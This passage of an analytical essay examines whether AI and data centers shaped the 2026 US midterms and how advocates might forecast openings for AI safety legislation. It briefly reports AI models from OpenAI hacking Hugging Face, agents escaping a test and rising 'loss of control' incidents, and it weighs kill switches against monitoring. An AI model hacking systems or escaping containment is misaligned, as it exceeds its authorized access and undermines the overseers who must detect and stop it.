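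None of these questions can measure how many votes changed. People are poor judges of why they voted, and a committed Democrat who calls data centers crucial would probably have voted for the Democrat anyway. The polls don't support Trahan's claim that it is "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won." The rating questions do support the weaker claim that many voters had an opinion about data centers and that a candidate could safely appeal to it.

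### How much of the Republican defeat was about AI

CBS News reported that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, but that would be true even if the issue had changed no votes. According to the CBS figures Lundry cites, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed. If an electorate had equal numbers of each and everyone voted for their own party, Democrats would get 58 percent of the opponents' votes (87 ÷ (87 + 62)). CBS News also found that Republicans who opposed data centers still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, much as partisans excuse their own side in experiments on blame.

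An exit poll for Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in competitive races (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). The advantage on data centers is evidence of a separate effect only if it is larger than the Democrats' general advantage would predict.

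The result had plenty of other causes. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran with its effect on petrol, and the usual swing against the president's party. That party has lost House seats in every midterm since 1946 except 1998 and 2002. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

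The effect of AI on the vote is hard to separate from the effect of prices because voters connected the two. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that anger about data centers fed broader anger about the cost of living. Lundry thinks people were angry about their bills first and opposed data centers because they could vote against them. The polls fit both accounts, but only Reason's implies that Republicans would have lost fewer votes without the AI boom. Lundry's implies that the same voters would have found something else to blame.

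*Newsweek* had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. The article didn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who won. If 80 percent of Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, we would expect 12 of 15 losers to be boosters even if their views on AI had no effect on the results.

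The best-known individual contests have the same weakness. Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points in Ohio after calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who strongly opposed data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. But Democrats won unexpectedly in many places that year, and journalists naturally look for data centers where Democrats won.

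As a rough estimate, suppose data centers decided the votes of 3 percent of people, the share who called them most important in TrueDot's poll, and half of those people switched from Republican to Democrat. The margin would shift 3 points toward the Democrats, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That could decide a close House race but not Brown's. The true share in Ohio may have been higher, because the campaign there focused so heavily on data centers.

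A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts. If AI hurt the party apart from other issues, those who had promoted data centers should have lost more ground since 2024 than those who had opposed them. The losses should also be larger in precincts near a planned site. Researchers could check both with precinct results.

### What the campaigns said and who paid for it

Campaigns acted as though the subject mattered. *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, found ads about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor. Democrats ran such ads in 125 races and Republicans in 28, so both parties ran them in at least 17. The group had found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats or their allies mentioned large technology companies.

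The count includes any race in which a campaign ran at least one ad matching the search terms, which included "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" as well as "data center", so it doesn't measure how much campaigns talked about AI. The most common themes were living costs and corruption. Spending estimates vary widely. Tech Oversight cites $60 million for ads on technology and AI, while *Newsweek* reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers alone.

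Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for these ads without testing them first. But Reason reports an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats little to attack. Campaigns may also have used the message most where they expected a difficult race. Tech Oversight found the message in 74 percent of the Republican-held districts that Democrats most wanted to win, but in about half of the districts where Democrats were defending vulnerable members.

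One campaign came unusually close to testing whether voters blame politicians for AI policy. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of ads against four House Republicans who had voted in 2025 for the budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI laws. At least two, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, lost. But the ads began less than a week before election day, and the group had chosen competitive districts. Nearly every House Republican had voted for the same bill, so the vote can't explain why some lost and others survived.

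Leading the Future, backed by prominent technology investors and Greg Brockman, wants light AI regulation, while Public First favours stronger safeguards. These groups had the most direct interest in AI policy and together spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but *Three midterm tests of AI's political influence* (Curi, 2026) found that their television and digital ads largely left AI out. If voters didn't know that a candidate's backers cared about AI, a win or loss is very weak evidence of what those voters wanted on AI policy.

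The groups' records are inconclusive for that reason. *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (Lansing, 2026) describes "mixed results" for candidates Anthropic had funded. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI transparency law, won a House seat in San Francisco, but a Democrat was almost certain to win there. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's original AI law, won a competitive seat from a Republican in a year when many other Democrats did the same.

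Industry money didn't guarantee victory. Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million from AI interests and lost to a Democrat who ran ads about "Data Center Darline". Husted also lost, despite supportive spending by Elon Musk, the largest donor of the midterms. These defeats don't prove that the money backfired, because donors often give most to candidates who are already at risk of losing. But they may make other senators less confident that industry money can protect them.

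### Projects lost more clearly than politicians

The only demonstrable voter backlash over AI in 2026 was against local projects. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the council's decision to rezone land for data centers. They could reject the project without voting out any councillors or deciding which party was responsible. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these local votes.

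Companies lost building sites and may lose more. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Evidently, people can want an industry treated more harshly without basing their vote on it. A party could take their support as permission to regulate, but a reluctant party has less to fear from doing nothing if the issue doesn't decide votes.

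Individual officials have usually lost their positions because an inquiry or their own party made it hard to stay, as in the Netherlands. No American officeholder's defeat in 2026 can yet be confidently traced to an AI accident or to a position on AI safety. Husted's defeat is the one most plausibly explained by data centers. He had sponsored a bill to stop households paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but Congress didn't pass it. Even if it had, voters might not have believed that he had changed his mind so late.

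Republicans lost heavily under unified government, as the clarity argument predicts for any unpopular outcome. It is uncertain whether AI added to the loss. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost in November 2026 and Shapiro won, so moving toward voters on data centers was evidently not enough to keep a Republican in office.

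## Whether openings for regulation can be forecast

To forecast their next chance to pass an AI safety law, supporters can look up election dates and estimate how often AI incidents happen. Predicting whom the public will blame for an incident is much harder.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a law becomes possible when officials are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political conditions are favourable. These usually develop separately, and he called the short period when they coincide a policy window. An election can open a window by changing who holds power, and a disaster can do so by drawing attention to a problem.

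Kingdon counted many things as drawing attention, including a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) thought this too broad and prefers a narrower definition, in which a focusing event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and the public learns of it at about the same time as policymakers. A forecaster can count such events. Slow job losses wouldn't qualify, and neither would an accident that a company kept quiet.

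Attention and a ready proposal are not enough to pass regulation when political conditions are unfavorable, as they were in Congress in September 2026. On 14 September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. The same month, the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have made developers install an emergency shutdown (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

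Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one explanation for such stalemates, the "policy monopoly". A settled group controls how people understand an issue and who decides it, so policy barely moves for years and then changes abruptly when the group loses control. This pattern makes forecasting harder, because a long quiet period looks the same whether or not a change is close.

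### What a forecaster can know in advance

Some openings come on known dates. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and the next presidential election is on 7 November 2028. Congress also passes a defence bill every year and needs new spending laws by 1 October. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats could try to insert AI rules into bills like these. They could do so without an accident to prompt them. Courts publish hearing dates too, though judges move them and their rulings are harder to predict. An expiring law is not a firm deadline, because Congress can extend it, as it did with the transportation law that was supposed to include the rail safety rules.

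A forecaster might reasonably estimate how many AI incidents will happen next year without knowing whether the worst will come in March, when Congress is in session, or in August, when it is in recess.

Who will be blamed for an AI harm becomes clear only afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, but the public did not learn who was responsible until 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its own models were, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, expects much longer delays in other cases. Investigators may discover AI's part in a cyberattack only after Congress has responded with ordinary cybersecurity rules.

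The outages of November 2026, a current example, disrupted email, air travel and banking, and many people connected them with AI. According to Giella, the director of national intelligence said that investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation. If a later inquiry found that an AI system had caused one of the outages, that outage would no longer be in the news.

### How fast attention fades

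*Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) measured public attention to hurricanes by counting mentions of them in a 10 percent sample of all Twitter posts from 2009 to 2019. For a typical major storm, 90 percent of the season's mentions had appeared within one to four days. Mentions of Hurricane Harvey took 15 days to reach 90 percent, and mentions of Hurricane Maria took 175.

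Hurricane Maria had the lowest peak in attention of the eight most damaging storms, partly because it hit Puerto Rico rather than the mainland. But people kept talking about it because the crisis continued. For AI, this suggests that a failure that leaves a city without power for two months would hold attention far longer than a dramatic break-in that engineers fix in a day.

García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, found a similar pattern in visits to Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes. The initial rapid decline in visits usually ended within three to ten days, regardless of the number of deaths. The death toll affected the size of the peak only in crashes that killed more than about 40 people. After allowing for deaths, a crash by a North American airline drew about 50 times as much attention from English-language readers as one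 by an African airline.

Clicks and hashtags measure curiosity, not demand for a law. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) examines petition signatures and donations, which take more commitment, after 44 shootings between 2011 and 2021. Shootings with above-average news coverage led to surges in both, but only for gun control, although searches for gun rights also rose. Shootings with little coverage had almost no effect. National news coverage may therefore matter more than the number of incidents.

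The fastest of the disaster laws, on accounting fraud, still took about a month to pass after WorldCom's admission. Most of the initial attention would normally have faded by then, so something has to renew it, such as a lawsuit, a series of hearings or a second accident. Warnings from AI company staff and the election campaign may have renewed attention after the Hugging Face break-in.

### What incident counts can and cannot show

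The AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). By September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an incident numbered 1697. If the numbers roughly track the total, contributors added about 45 incidents a month. But incident 1697 concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. That harm is very unlikely to lead Congress to regulate advanced AI models.

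*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six conditions for an incident to reach a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If 80 percent of incidents passed each stage, 26 percent would reach the database (0.8⁶), compared with fewer than 5 percent if 60 percent passed each stage. A moderate change in reporting habits could therefore look like a fivefold change in harm.

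*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI increases reporting, while familiarity reduces it because routine failures stop being news. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 AI-assisted cyberattacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It warns that its counts show what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened". Only 57 of the 289 attacks it lists since 2023 had reports from two or more independent publishers.

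Companies know about far more incidents than the databases record. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other firms, most with no known harm outside the company. Financial disclosures don't fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with filings to the US securities regulator, but had to leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

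Mandatory incident reporting would help with forecasting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told both European regulators and the public about the Hugging Face break-in, and cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. A new reporting duty would also suddenly increase the number of recorded incidents, so forecasters would have to avoid mistaking better records for more accidents.

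For political forecasting, the total number of AI incidents is more useful than the rate per use, because voters react to accidents they see on the news. Safety researchers often want the rate, to learn whether the systems are getting safer.

### A worked estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose companies and governments disclose 12 serious AI incidents a year, and one in ten becomes national news. Suppose Congress could realistically work on a new bill in six months of the year. If an "opening" is a nationally known incident that happens during those months, the expected number is 12 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.6 a year.

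The chance of at least one opening in the six months is about 45 percent. Dividing the six months into n short intervals gives each a 0.6/n chance of an opening, so the chance of no opening in any of them is (1 − 0.6/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, which leaves 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 0.45, for at least one opening.

If one opening in five yields a law, the expected number of successful openings is 0.12, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent. Taking a fifth of 45 percent gives 9 percent, which is slightly too low because some years have more than one opening.

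Doubling any input has the same effect on the result, so the input that forecasters know least about matters most. The number of incidents matters less than it seems. Forecasters using a looser definition might count 120 incidents a year, but if only one in 100 became national news, the total would still be 1.2 nationally known incidents a year. The table combines those two inputs and changes one row at a time.

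| Input | Starting value | Low and high values | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally known incidents a year | 1.2 | 0.6 and 3 | 6% and 26% |
| Usable months | 6 | 4 and 9 | 8% and 16% |
| Share of openings that yield a law | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 and 4 in 7 | 3% and 29% |

The share of openings that yield a law affects the forecast most. Its high value is the proportion among the seven famous American disasters, which is surely too high for a typical accident. No incident database can supply this share, because it depends on who gets the blame and who can block a bill.

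The formula also assumes that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, which is probably wrong. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project, recorded more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). A new model can cause many similar failures, and journalists look for more failures after one becomes famous.

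Suppose nationally known incidents always come in groups of three. The expected number of incidents is still 0.6, but the expected number of groups is 0.2, so the chance of at least one incident falls from 45 to 18 percent. If Congress treats each group as a single opening with the usual one-in-five chance, the chance of a law is 4 percent. But all four disaster laws followed a second disaster, so a group of three may be much more persuasive than one incident. If 70 percent of groups led to a law, the chance of a law would be 13 percent. Clustering could therefore make a law either less or more likely.

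### Bargain or veto from January 2027

The estimate covers only laws that follow an accident. Under the divided government that begins in January 2027, a law could also come from an ordinary legislative deal in which Democrats get binding safety rules and Republicans get limits on state laws.

There is a reasonable case that such a bargain will happen. Trump has said he would probably make deals with a Democratic Congress, and some Republicans already want rules. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, have proposed national standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. Part of the industry also wants a law, including OpenAI, which called for mandatory national safety requirements in September. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring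 a federal standard.

The best sign of a bargain would be four or more Republican senators sponsoring a bill that preempts only some state laws. Another sign would be committee leaders from both parties putting the same text into the annual defence bill. Friendly hearings and joint letters are weak signs because they commit nobody to a vote.

One reason to expect veto politics is that Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, which Claims Journal gives as the reason any bill faces "steep odds". Another is that Democrats can gain a lot without passing a law, because their committee chairs can keep the issue alive until 2028 by making AI executives testify. The sign of veto politics would be Democratic leaders holding a vote on a stricter bill after a veto threat, without changing it to attract Republicans.

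Because of the filibuster, such a bill would probably fail in the Senate before Trump could veto it. A veto would mean that at least four Republican senators had let the bill through. It would therefore be evidence of more cross-party support than a failed Senate vote, although journalists would probably present it as the greater defeat.

If 40 percent of openings led to a law under bargaining and 5 percent did under veto politics, the chance of a law after an accident in 2027 would be 21 percent or 3 percent, respectively. A forecaster who thought bargaining and veto politics equally likely would put it at 12 percent, close to the original estimate. The first few months of the new Congress should show which kind of politics prevails, and knowing that would improve the forecast more than another year of incident data.

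### The advice to keep a bill ready

Many advocates conclude that since they can't predict the accident, they should prepare for it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, mainly tried to prepare legislation and discuss it with Congress before a crisis, according to a comment on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm recommends spending years getting to know legislative staff and circulating proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* suggests that every AI organisation write detailed plans for its one to three most likely crises and update them twice a year. It argues that officials had no time to think after the attacks of September 2001 and the 2008 financial crisis, and relied on ideas they already had.

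The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of this advice. Some people who had planned along the lines of the checklist found the planning very helpful. Two House bills followed within days, one largely drafted beforehand, but neither had passed by December. Preparation evidently helps produce a bill quickly, but others can still block it.

A prepared bill may also address the wrong danger. Leicht compares AI policy after a shock to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications built for the previous war. After agents escaped from a test, legislators proposed kill switches, while Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, argued for mandatory monitoring on the grounds that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist a shutdown. Even if Gates is wrong about the danger, a kill switch is of little use if nobody notices that an agent has escaped. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intruder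 days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

*Radical Optionality* proposes an alternative in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but build up the information, staff and legal powers to regulate competently once the need is clear. This would reduce the risk of preparing for the wrong accident, but it would leave more to the discretion of whoever is president. New powers also require a law, so supporters face the same blocked Congress.

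Public blame may focus on data centers instead of model safety. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* suggests this is because people see the buildings going up near their homes, whereas one AI company's agent hacking another AI company "sounds like their problem". Chuck Schumer, whom colleagues expect to lead the Senate in 2027, has named protection from data centers' energy costs as a priority. A law on electricity bills could satisfy much of the public's anger without requiring any safety tests. Leicht also warns that the first big shock matters most, because politicians take positions then and defend them later.

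Advocates can respond partly by choosing which policy area to work in. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to the existing policy area most favourable to it. They found that this was easier when AI was new to state legislatures, before lobbying became better organised. A sponsor might present an incident-reporting bill as cybersecurity, where the parties have few long-standing disagreements, but the bill could then end up covering only cyberattacks.

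Companies also use these openings. Birkland found that interest groups mobilise after disasters and often try to expand or contain the issue. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI urged congressional offices to "act now" on safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The company also backed four California bills. Such support could bring in Republican votes that advocates can't win alone, but it also gives the company influence over the wording, and advocates with a bill ready should expect lobbyists to propose a different one.

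A strategy that depends on people getting hurt is also uncomfortable. Preparing for accidents is easy to defend, since hospitals do it without wanting any. But *On using crises to shift political will for AI* also advises advocates to amplify the incidents that best support their preferred policies. Amplifying an incident is acceptable if the account is accurate and the policy would have addressed the harm. It becomes manipulation if advocates exaggerate a small failure, or use a bereaved family's story to promote a rule unrelated to the death. Exaggeration is also a practical risk, and the checklist's author admits that declaring a crisis too early could damage everyone else's credibility.

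A decent test for advocates is whether they would help prevent the accident that would most help their bill. Reporting near misses, as Trahan proposes, would ease the conflict between preventing accidents and passing the bill, because Congress could learn from failures that hurt nobody. Leicht doubts that near misses make national headlines, so legislators may learn from them without feeling much pressure to act.

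### How to score a forecast

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters after the midterms that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate." Nobody can check this forecast, because it has no number, deadline or definition of legislation. A checkable forecast would give the probability that, by 31 December 2027, a federal statute will require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent safety tests or report serious incidents.

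The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 11 percent scores 0.01 if no law passes and 0.79 if one does. One question isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so forecasters should answer many, including whether each state will pass a similar law.

If ten of the 50 states pass AI safety laws, a forecaster who gave every state a 20 percent chance would have a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.16. A second forecaster might give 12 states a 50 percent chance and the rest 10 percent. If seven of those 12 and three of the others pass laws, the second forecaster would score about 0.116, which is 28 percent better. The states are not 50 independent tests, because a national accident would affect all of them at once, so the comparison should run for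 several years.

Forecasters also need to define an opening before they look for one. If they wait until a law passes to decide that there was an opening, the theory can never be proved wrong. They could, for example, count an opening only if Congress holds a hearing within a fixed time after an incident. The Senate's hearing on the Hugging Face break-in came 71 days after OpenAI's announcement, so it would count under a 90-day limit but not under a 60-day one. Before an incident happens, forecasters could also record whom they expect news reports to blame in the first ten days, and how likely a law would be depending on who is blamed.
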